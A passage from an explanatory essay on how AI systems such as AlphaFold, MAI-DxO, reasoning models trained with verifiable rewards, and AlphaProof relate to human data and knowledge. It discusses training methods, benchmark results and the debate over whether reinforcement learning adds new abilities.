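The same distinction applies to Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score and each sees everyone's cards except their own. Sokota and colleagues set new records in it without human games, using the method behind Ataraxos. But in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) still describe coordinating with people as an open problem. They trained stand-ins for human partners on a large collection of human games and gave other researchers only 3,079 to learn from, to encourage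 methods that learn human conventions from few examples.

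## Protein structure and medical diagnosis: superhuman results from data that people collected

A game-playing program can play millions of games on a computer and learn each result from the rules. Nobody has a simulator that does the same for proteins or patients, so AI systems in biology and medicine have to learn from data that people collected. That does not necessarily limit them to human level, because only some human data records human judgement, such as a moderator's label on an offensive post. The rest records measurements, such as the planetary positions in Brahe's journal.

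In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft on AI and innovation, Cunningham imagines an AI model that can tell a chick's sex by sight when people can't. A model trained on people's guesses would learn little about how to do this, but one trained on pictures of chicks, each labelled with the sex of the grown bird, might find a difference that nobody had noticed.

### How AlphaFold learned protein structure

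A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which affects what the protein does. Biologists know the sequence of amino acids in billions of proteins. Working out a single structure in the laboratory can take months or years, and by 2021 experimenters had done it for only about 100,000 different proteins. In principle the shape follows from physics, but simulating the forces takes too much computation even for medium-sized proteins, so the only dependable way to check a predicted structure is by experiment.

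*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind network that made such predictions accurate. It takes in a protein's sequence, the sequences of related proteins from other organisms and the structures of a few similar proteins, if available.

The related sequences contain clues about the protein's shape. *Starting at Go* explains that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, even if they are far apart along the chain. Suppose a large amino acid at position 20 presses against a small one at position 90. If a mutation puts a smaller one at position 20, it leaves a gap that a larger one at position 90 can fill. If the two positions change together across many species, they are probably close together in the folded protein.

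AlphaFold keeps an estimate of how each pair of positions is related and revises it through 48 layers before working out where the atoms go. DeepMind built some geometry into these layers. For any three positions A, B and C, the distances must satisfy

$$d_{AC} \le d_{AB} + d_{BC}$$

so the network revises its estimate for each pair using the other two sides of such triangles. Jumper and colleagues think this kind of built-in knowledge helped the network learn from limited data. They added little chemistry by hand, though. AlphaFold places hydrogen bonds well without a formula for scoring them, and a final clean-up with a conventional physics model removes implausible details without making the structure more accurate.

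The network learned from experimental structures released up to April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. DeepMind then used a form of distillation to train on unlabelled sequences as well. An initial model predicted structures for 355,993 sequences, and DeepMind kept the predictions in which the model was most confident. It then trained a new network from scratch, taking 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from the experimental structures.

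AlphaFold improved by learning from its own predictions. The initial model had all the related sequences, while the new network had to reach the same answer from only some of them and often only part of the protein. Training this way made the new network considerably more accurate. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned from games whose winners were determined by the rules of Go, AlphaFold trained on predictions that no experiment had checked.

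### The CASP14 contest and what accuracy depended on

CASP is a blind test held every two years. As *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* describes it, the organisers typically give teams the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved but not yet published, and the teams have three weeks to predict them. One measure of error is

$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}$$

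where $d_i$ is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of amino acid $i$ once the two structures are lined up. Jumper and colleagues leave out the 5% of amino acids that fit worst.

At the CASP14 contest in 2020, AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the best of the other 145 entries. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. AlphaFold also did well outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newly published protein chains that had no close match in its training data.

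Most of AlphaFold's CASP predictions were about as accurate as experimental measurements. Experimenters already knew those structures, but DeepMind then predicted structures for the whole set of human proteins, many of which nobody had measured. AlphaFold went beyond existing human knowledge by supplying accurate structures that people did not have.

In 2020, protein structure prediction could still improve without more experimental structures. The Protein Data Bank was open to every team, and several of AlphaFold's competitors used the large sequence collection that DeepMind's researchers had helped to build. AlphaFold's error was about a third of theirs because its method got more out of similar data.

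Compute seems to have mattered less than it did in Go. Training one AlphaFold model took 128 TPU cores about 11 days, or roughly 4 core-years, compared with the 41 TPU-years that Wu estimated for AlphaZero's main Go run, though the chips differ and DeepMind trained several AlphaFold models. DeepMind trained the network until it stopped improving, so training longer on the same data would have added little. At the contest, DeepMind also ran the main part of the network several times for each protein, but it later found that dropping the repeats made AlphaFold eight times faster and left its accuracy almost unchanged. Feeding each predicted structure back into the network for refinement did improve accuracy markedly, and a larger network might have helped too.

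To test how much the data mattered, Jumper and colleagues repeated the CASP14 predictions without some of the related sequences. They measured the effect in points of GDT, a score out of 100 based on how many amino acids the prediction places close to their measured positions. AlphaFold had averaged 88 across 96 targets, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*.

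| Sequence collection removed | Average loss in GDT points |
|---|---|
| BFD | 0.4 |
| MGnify | 0.7 |
| Both | 6.1 |

Each collection could mostly substitute for the other, so removing both reduced accuracy much more than removing either one. Even with both removed, most predictions barely changed, though a few lost more than 20 points. AlphaFold's accuracy drops sharply when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives, and relatives beyond about 100 add little. More sequencing would therefore help most with proteins that have few known relatives.

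AlphaFold 2 was also much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with different proteins. Jumper and colleagues expected a later system to solve this. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with one another and with DNA, RNA and small molecules. It has a new network design and was trained on more kinds of molecules from the same archive, so neither a larger model nor new measurements alone can explain its gains.

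The Protein Data Bank also limits AlphaFold because it contains proteins under the conditions in which experimenters managed to measure them. Training teaches the network to predict the structure most likely to appear in that archive, so it has had little chance to learn a different shape that a protein takes under conditions nobody has studied. Training on measurements can make a model more accurate than human judgement, but the model still depends on what people chose to measure.

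### Diagnosing simulated patients

Medical language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, including textbooks, research papers and case reports. These texts contain many measurements, usually alongside a doctor's interpretation. In October 2026 a Microsoft team published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that makes a language model work through a case in steps. Most medical AI models instead examine all the symptoms and test results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

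In *SDBench*, a benchmark by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the system gets a short case summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. It can ask questions and order tests until it is ready to commit to a diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" program with the full case file supplies the answers, and makes up realistic results for any tests the real patient never had. A judge program then scores the diagnosis against the true one on a five-point scale, where a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

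The hardest cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes difficult diagnoses for doctors to learn from. The study's preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), used 304 consecutive cases published between 2017 and 2025. It also reported that a panel of physicians had checked 508 of the gatekeeper's answers.

MAI-DxO got 83% of the journal's cases right. Physicians got 22% right without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and web search, according to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On cases from American emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

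The physicians in the *Science* study had access to references, which answers part of an earlier objection. In the 2025 preprint, 21 generalists scored 19.9% against MAI-DxO's 85%, but The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that they worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. The physicians in the *Science* study were still generalists, and 박 relays a comment from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. The study therefore shows that MAI-DxO beats a typical generalist in the same simulation, but it is still unknown whether it would beat the best individual doctor.

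A system could gain a large lead over generalists by pooling what doctors already know, without any new medical knowledge. Suppose cases are spread evenly over ten specialities, and each of ten doctors diagnoses 90% of cases correctly in their own speciality and 30% elsewhere. Each doctor is right 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36% of the time. A system that matches the right specialist on every case is right 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show that pooling could produce a gap as large as the one Microsoft measured.

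Two details of the study fit this explanation. Physicians who could consult references did better than those who could not, so if the two groups were otherwise similar, missing knowledge caused at least some of the errors. MAI-DxO's lead was larger on the journal's rare and confusing cases (47 percentage points) than on the emergency cases (33 points), as one would expect if its main advantage were knowledge of diseases that generalists seldom see.

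In one of the study's examples, described by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a patient had repeated falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO identified that the patient had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit, proposed scurvy and confirmed it with a vitamin C test. Doctors have known about scurvy for centuries, so the difficulty was in connecting the symptoms to the patient's surgery and diet.

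MAI-DxO makes these connections by having one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one chooses up to three tests per round, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one tracks the cost of tests, and one checks the work. The researchers had found that GPT-5 and the older model o3 sometimes stuck to their first idea. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a separate study in which models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities. MAI-DxO uses test-time compute to keep considering several possible diagnoses, which helps the model use knowledge it already has.

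The benchmark could not have detected an advance beyond existing medical knowledge, because doctors had already solved every case and the judge marked answers against their solutions. If a system had recognised a disease unknown to medicine, the judge would have marked its answer wrong. MAI-DxO's results are what one would expect from a knowledge-sharing model, but they don't prove that it could never find anything new. To test that, researchers would need it to make predictions that later measurements could confirm, such as which patients will respond to a treatment when doctors can't tell in advance.

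### Does automated science have to wait for experiments?

Lee argued that new knowledge has to come from slow trials in the world. Cunningham discusses a similar argument about automated science, citing Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) for the point that an automated biologist would still need a laboratory. If a research project takes one month of thinking and nine months of experiments, an AI that thought instantly would shorten it only from ten months to nine. But if the AI could also replace two-thirds of the experiments by predicting their results, the project would take three months.

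Cunningham's reply again depends on simple hidden structure. In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* he compares innovation to searching a landscape for its lowest point, where each location is a possible design and its height is the cost. In a random landscape, the heights are unrelated. After $N$ trials, the chance that the next one beats all the others is

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

or 1 in 100 after 99 trials, and intelligence can't improve it beyond avoiding places already tried. In a rugged landscape, nearby heights are similar but distant ones are not, so simple extrapolation from the nearest trials works as well as anything. A regular landscape has a deeper pattern, which means that every past trial can help to predict the next. Only there does Cunningham expect better reasoning to save many experiments.

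Cunningham lists protein folding as regular, and AlphaFold supports this. The patterns in about 100,000 measured structures were enough to predict many others, and a prediction that takes minutes can replace months of laboratory work. But people had to collect those structures first. AlphaFold also needs related sequences, and Cunningham lists mapping a genome as random, because nobody can work out an organism's DNA without reading it. So even in one of the best cases for his argument, AI relied on experimental results, both measured structures and sequences, to replace further laboratory work.

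It is also hard to know in advance which kind of landscape a problem has. Cunningham says that many domains looked hopelessly complicated until someone found a simple structure in them. That is a reason not to assume that experiments will always hold AI back, but it doesn't help much in predicting where they won't. He also lists discovering candidate drugs as regular. Even if he is right, a good candidate still has to be tested in patients, and the trial has to run long enough to show whether the drug works or causes harm.

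Diagnosis works the same way on a smaller scale. Medical knowledge lets a doctor, or MAI-DxO, skip most of the possible tests, and better reasoning can reduce the number further. In the scurvy case, reasoning led the system to the right test, but it still needed the patient's blood result to confirm the diagnosis. Microsoft has now begun a slower experiment, a study of MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where no case file lists the right answer in advance.

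## Language models trained on checkable answers: new ability or better use of old ability?

AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from its own. Reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer, learn in the same order. Pretraining, in which a network learns to predict human text, produces a base model. Many developers then fine-tune this model on worked solutions. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming and a computer checks its answers. Researchers disagree about whether practising on these problems teaches a model anything new or only helps it use what it learned from people.

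### The supply of human text

Pretraining uses text faster than people write it. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast that the largest training sets would match the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032 if the trend continued. They expected this slightly sooner if developers overtrained their models, meaning they used more text than makes the best use of the training compute. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites an estimate of 2028, or 2026 with heavy overtraining.

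Developers stretch the supply of training data by training on the same text several times, paying specialists to write problems and solutions, and generating synthetic data with existing models. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* warns that synthetic text lacks the variety of human language. That matters less if the aim is to teach a particular skill. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) recommends adding real or synthetic examples that require a model to find and combine facts, starting early in pretraining. When developers hold such examples back, even the simplest two-step reasoning starts to appear only in models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training. Adding a missing skill afterwards takes about as long as pretraining did.

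Reinforcement learning needs far less human material. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model for 100,000 GPU-hours on repeated passes through about 53,000 mathematics problems. People supplied the problems and final answers, but the model wrote its own solutions.

### One training step

In the basic setup that Khatri and colleagues used, each training step starts with 48 problems. The model makes 16 attempts at each, and a program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a widely used training method, then compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

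$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 attempts. If 4 of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, with a limit on how much a single update can change the model. The updated model then makes the next attempts.

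If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would succeed in only about one in every 625 groups. DeepMind faced a similar problem in StarCraft II and used human games to get around it.

### The case that training adds nothing new

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether trained models could solve problems that their base models could not. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

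$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a pass@256 of $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. To estimate pass@k reliably, researchers make a larger number of attempts, $n$, count the successes, $c$, and calculate the share of all possible groups of $k$ that contain at least one success:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Training can raise a model's average accuracy and still reduce the number of problems it solves when given many attempts. For example, a base model might solve problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training might change these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt would rise from 10.5% to 45%. But over 256 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve A and have a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model would solve only A.

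Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The clearest figures come from Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on 2,000 competition problems and tested on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
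| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A base model eventually solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues read the base models' solutions to the hardest problems and found at least one with valid reasoning for most of those problems, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. They also found that a base model assigned high probability to the solutions its trained version wrote, although they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, and that the base model's abilities limit those of the trained version.

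Distillation did not have this limit. A model trained on the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues think reinforcement learning is more restricted because the space of possible texts is so large. A language model has to stay close to what it learned in pretraining, since text far from that is usually nonsense and earns no reward.

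Their data provide stronger evidence that training improves accuracy on single attempts than that it narrows a model's abilities. When they compared six training algorithms in shorter runs, pass@256 on the test problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%. On MATH500, an easier test, all six finished slightly above the base model. The large, consistent gain was in single-attempt accuracy, which more than doubled.

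That gain is very useful in practice. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs 69 attempts for an even chance of solving a problem, and someone still has to recognise the right answer. If training raises the success rate to 50%, one attempt gives the same chance. In AlphaGo Zero, gains of this kind also improved the next round of search. Yue and colleagues' result suggests that this feedback was weak or missing in the language models they tested.

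### Problems that the base model could not solve

Other researchers have trained models for longer, or on tasks that base models almost never solve, and found larger changes. In ProRL, a 2025 project, researchers trained a small model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for 16,000 GPU-hours. According to Khatri and colleagues, the training uncovered solution methods beyond the base model's abilities. The gains came on tasks where the base model had done poorly, such as puzzles about shapes made of letters.

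In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a cleaner test from Manufactoria, an old browser game in which players design factories that sort robots. They turned the game into a new programming language and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have read the solutions. On one family of 100 test puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each one. Ordinary training with a pass or fail reward did not improve the model, as the formula for $A_i$ predicts.

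Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Training with this reward alone soon stalled, with almost no program passing every test, but it had made full passes just common enough for the model to learn from. When they went back to rewarding only programs that passed every test, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

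The base model's true success rate could have been above zero, but it must have been tiny. If it had averaged even 1 in 4,000, those 12,800 attempts would have produced about three successes. People also helped by deciding how to award partial credit.

Training a model on an artificial language lets researchers see what it learns. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small network to apply simple rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then trained it to reduce long strings to a single letter, rewarding it only for ending on the right one. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would have taken more text than the network could write, so it had to find shortcuts.

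At the two hardest levels, the base model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts. After training, the network could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. During training, it first got better at the basic rules and later combined them. For example, it learned to turn "bae" directly into "a", which merges the two rules above. Pretraining included no such steps. The network reused the shortcuts it found. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for a 4-billion-parameter language model that simplified logical circuits.

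The researchers also tried training the network only to copy its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first but soon levelled off, because a successful attempt can contain invalid steps and copying it trains the network to repeat them. GRPO also uses failed attempts, so it discourages steps that appear more often in those than in successful ones.

### Combining familiar skills

Learning to combine skills may depend on practising combinations. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model invented functions that transform strings of letters. Reinforcement learning on one function at a time made the model better at those functions, but the model still couldn't apply one function to the output of another. Practice on simple combinations taught it to handle more complicated ones. The skill carried over to a different task, provided the model already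 knew that task's individual operations.

This may explain the weaker results in *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests. Models trained on separate skills often scored above 69% on those skills, but the gains did not reliably extend to problems that needed two skills together. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems where the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three, a model with 4 billion parameters trained this way scored 69%, compared with 40% for one trained on single problems. These are average scores, though, so the untrained model might have solved many of the same chains given enough attempts.

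In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models could then handle more numbers than they had practised with and build expressions of unfamiliar shapes. They learned balanced expressions, such as $(a+b)\times(c-d)$, before deeply nested ones, and some nested shapes remained difficult.

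None of these models had to invent an operation that was entirely missing from pretraining. On *OMEGA* problems that required a qualitatively different strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Sun and colleagues also found that their models handled harder and recombined versions of familiar programming problems but did poorly on problems that needed an unconventional solution.

### Which tasks separate the two sides

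The results conflict less once the tasks are sorted by how often the base model succeeds.

| Task | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (Yue and colleagues) | 96.2% | 95.4% | 256 |
| Competition mathematics (Yue and colleagues) | 69.1% | 63.9% | 256 |
| BoxNet, a planning task (Cheng and colleagues) | 34.0% | 51.0% | 1,024 |
| Manufactoria puzzles (Sun and colleagues) | 0% | 100% | 128 |

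The BoxNet figures come from *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), in which Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics only. After training, the model did better on most mathematics tests when allowed one attempt but worse when allowed 1,024. On BoxNet, which was not part of its training, it improved in both cases. Yuan and colleagues similarly point out that pass@k has little room to show a gain if the base model already solves nearly everything within the allowed attempts.

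Training also needs some successes to build on. In a controlled experiment, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains of up to 42% in pass@128 on tasks slightly harder than those in pretraining. The gains vanished when the tasks were already familiar or far too difficult. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that when models never solve a problem, they need some outside help, such as an ordered series of easier problems.

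However, a higher pass@k does not prove that a model has learned a new method. Suppose a base model uses the right method once in 10,000 attempts. It has about a 10% chance of using it in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the rate to 1 in 100, success becomes almost certain, even though the base model could already use the method. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that shifts of this kind can account for both gains and losses.

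They also compared the methods their model used before and after training. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7, but 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model would never have used those methods.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found no new methods. They taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both. After training on harder puzzles, the models that knew only one method stayed at about 50% to 60% accuracy. The model that knew both learned which to use for each kind of puzzle and passed 95%. The runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, whereas the shortcuts in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment became common only after several thousand.

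In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes moved a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices. It also made some wrong moves more likely, which helps explain why larger models solved hardly any more puzzles within 16 attempts after reinforcement learning than before it.

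Lowering the temperature would have suppressed such rare moves. Shen and colleagues tested whether this kind of uniform sharpening could explain the effect of reinforcement learning, and found only a moderate fit.

Old and new ability are also hard to distinguish in long solutions. If a proof takes 200 steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises the rate to 99% per step, it will succeed in about 13% of attempts. The model could already do each step, but only after this improvement can it complete the proof with a realistic amount of compute.

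Yue and colleagues were therefore probably right about the tasks and training runs they studied, but the base model is not a fixed limit in practice. It is also a different limit from human knowledge, because a base model's possible outputs can include correct solutions that nobody has written down. AI proofs of open problems show that systems built on such models can find some of these solutions.

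### Returns to more training

If compute drives progress, the amount of improvement it buys matters as well. Khatri and colleagues found that accuracy during reinforcement learning follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the compute spent, $R_0$ is the starting accuracy and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. For example, a model with $R_0$ = 20%, $A$ = 61%, $B$ = 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 10,000 GPU-hours reaches 40.5% after 10,000 hours, 57% after 100,000 and just under 61% after a million. The first tenfold increase in compute adds almost 17 points, and the next adds only about 3.

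The starting point and speed in this example are invented, but 61% is the ceiling Khatri and colleagues estimated for their best method in one comparison. In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. They tested on new problems from the same collection as the training problems, so the curves are weaker evidence of how performance would improve on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

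Several changes to the system raised the ceiling. Calculating the model's final probabilities more precisely raised it from 52% to 61% in one setup, though this made little difference once other improvements were in place. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Larger batches did the same. A much larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. So a plateau in one training run doesn't show that human knowledge has run out.

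Part of an S-curve looks like a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so a coming plateau is hard to detect. Cheng and colleagues fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two training runs and could barely distinguish the fits. By step 350, the model trained only on mathematics was still close to the straight line, while the one also trained on programming had begun to level off.

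Human data also affects how much reinforcement learning helps. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, the models that predicted human games best before reinforcement learning solved the most puzzles after it. Models trained on more games also improved faster. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained a billion-parameter language model on different amounts of mostly mathematical text, from 10 to 200 billion tokens.

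They also looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between the two stages. For their smallest model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew. With little compute, learning more from people helped most, but once the model had a good start, reinforcement learning helped more. Early reasoning models were probably still far from the best split. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, only 3.75% of what it had used on pretraining, and OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1, according to Khatri and colleagues.

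Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares the gains from more effective compute with the spread of human ability. On competitive programming and the AIME, OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about one standard deviation better than the model before. If each step took roughly ten times the compute, which seems plausible, a tenfold increase improved performance by about one standard deviation. The post calls this speculative, and three models from one company on two kinds of checkable problem are weak evidence for a general rule.

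### Returns to more computation per problem

At test time, a model can write a longer chain of reasoning or make more attempts. The 7-billion-parameter base model in Yue and colleagues' experiment solved 10% of problems in one attempt and 69% within 256 attempts, an average gain of about 7 percentage points for each doubling. But the extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify the right answer, such as a proof checker or program tests.

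More attempts also help much less when success is very rare. If a model succeeds once in a billion attempts, 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail, and an even chance of at least one success would take about 700 million. Training can raise the success rate enough to make extra attempts useful. The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on training, because a model has to learn how to use the extra space. Khatri and colleagues' models reached a higher performance ceiling when they were trained with longer answers.

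### Self-play without human problems

Even this kind of training normally uses problems that people wrote. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a way to train without them. A language model proposes small programming tasks, a computer runs the code to establish the correct result, and the same model then tries to solve the tasks. In some tasks, the model is given a program and its input and must work out the output. In others, it must find an input that makes a given program produce a given output, or write a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs. The computer rejects code that fails to run, is unsafe or gives different results when run again.

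The model can generate any number of tasks, but they have to be the right difficulty. In Go, self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically, but a model that sets its own problems can drift towards ones it always solves or never solves, and it learns nothing from either kind under GRPO. The model may also keep proposing variations on familiar tasks, just as KataGo's self-play rarely produced the positions that exposed its weakness.

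*Absolute Zero* also starts from a pretrained model, so it does without human-written problems but keeps what the model learned from human text. Shen and colleagues think learning from experience alone has so far been impractical for language models, because a randomly initialised model would hardly ever earn a reward. Random characters almost never form a program worth testing, whereas even a random game of Go has a winner.

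## AlphaProof and the mathematical olympiads

DeepMind also adapted its Go method to mathematics with AlphaProof, which started from a language model instead of random play and learned to write proofs in Lean. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for pre-university students. DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in 2025.

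### A proof as a game for one player

In *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, Chen and Jiang (2026) explain how AlphaProof turns a proof into a game. A position is a list of statements still to prove, called goals, along with the facts available for proving each one. A move is a tactic, a short command such as "use induction". Lean carries out the command and returns the goals that remain, or an error if the command doesn't apply. The player wins when no goals are left.

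Suppose the goal is to prove that the first $n$ odd numbers always add up to $n^2$. The induction tactic replaces this with two goals. The first is the starting case, $n = 0$. The second is to show that if the claim holds for $k$ numbers, it also holds for $k+1$. The next odd number is $2k+1$, so the second goal comes down to

$$k^2 + (2k+1) = (k+1)^2$$

which is simple algebra.

Each tactic costs one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal, only the longest branch counts. If $V(s)$ is the best score from goal $s$ onwards, and the best tactic leads to goals $s_1, \dots, s_m$, then

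$$V(s) = -1 + \min_i V(s_i)$$

where a finished branch counts as 0. If the starting case takes one tactic and the second goal takes three, the whole proof scores −4, although it uses five tactics. A chess engine similarly assumes that its opponent will choose the worst reply for it. A proof has no opponent, but it fails if even one of its goals can't be proved, so AlphaProof works first on the goal that looks hardest.

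The search otherwise resembles AlphaZero's. A network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps each goal needs, and the search concentrates on promising branches. A Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone, but a tactic can be any text, so the network generates a sample of tactics and the search keeps the ones that Lean accepts.

If the sample contains many duplicates, the search has few options. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small prover of the same type, built using open data, in which duplicates reduced the number of options in 32% of positions. Making the network vary the first token of each tactic raised the success rate by 2 percentage points when the search was small.

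Lean checks proofs reliably, but the software around it can have faults. Kripner and Straka found that their interface to Lean had accepted some invalid proofs, so they exported every proof their system produced and checked it again separately.

### Where the problems came from

Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, and self-play provides an opponent of the right strength. A theorem prover, however, needs many statements to prove, both easy and hard. People have written a huge number of mathematics problems in ordinary language, but far fewer in Lean.

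DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate mathematical problems into formal statements. According to Chen and Jiang, it turned about 1 million problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, into about 80 million statements. The translations did not have to be accurate. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that every prime number greater than 2 is odd, and the translation leaves out "greater than 2". The new statement is false, since 2 is prime and even, but it is still a usable exercise because AlphaProof also practised disproving statements.

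Human problems determined what AlphaProof practised on, but the practice did not require human solutions. Whenever AlphaProof found a proof or disproof that Lean accepted, DeepMind used it to train the network, which could then solve harder problems.

Another program chose which statements AlphaProof would attempt. It favoured those that AlphaProof had not yet solved or had solved only sometimes, and it allowed longer searches after repeated failures. Kripner and Straka's version instead gave less weight to statements that their prover had never solved despite several attempts. Both methods kept the difficulty close to the prover's level.

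AlphaProof also learned from human mathematics before it began practising. DeepMind first trained the network on hundreds of billions of tokens of code and mathematical text, then on steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Mathlib also supplied definitions and theorems that AlphaProof could use in its proofs. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) thanks the contributors to Lean and Mathlib, "without whom AlphaProof wouldn't have been possible".

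The practice stage ran for weeks before the competition. Chen and Jiang put the training compute at tens of thousands of TPU-days. Even 20,000 TPU-days would be about 55 TPU-years, somewhat more than AlphaZero's main Go run used.

### Training on variants of a single problem

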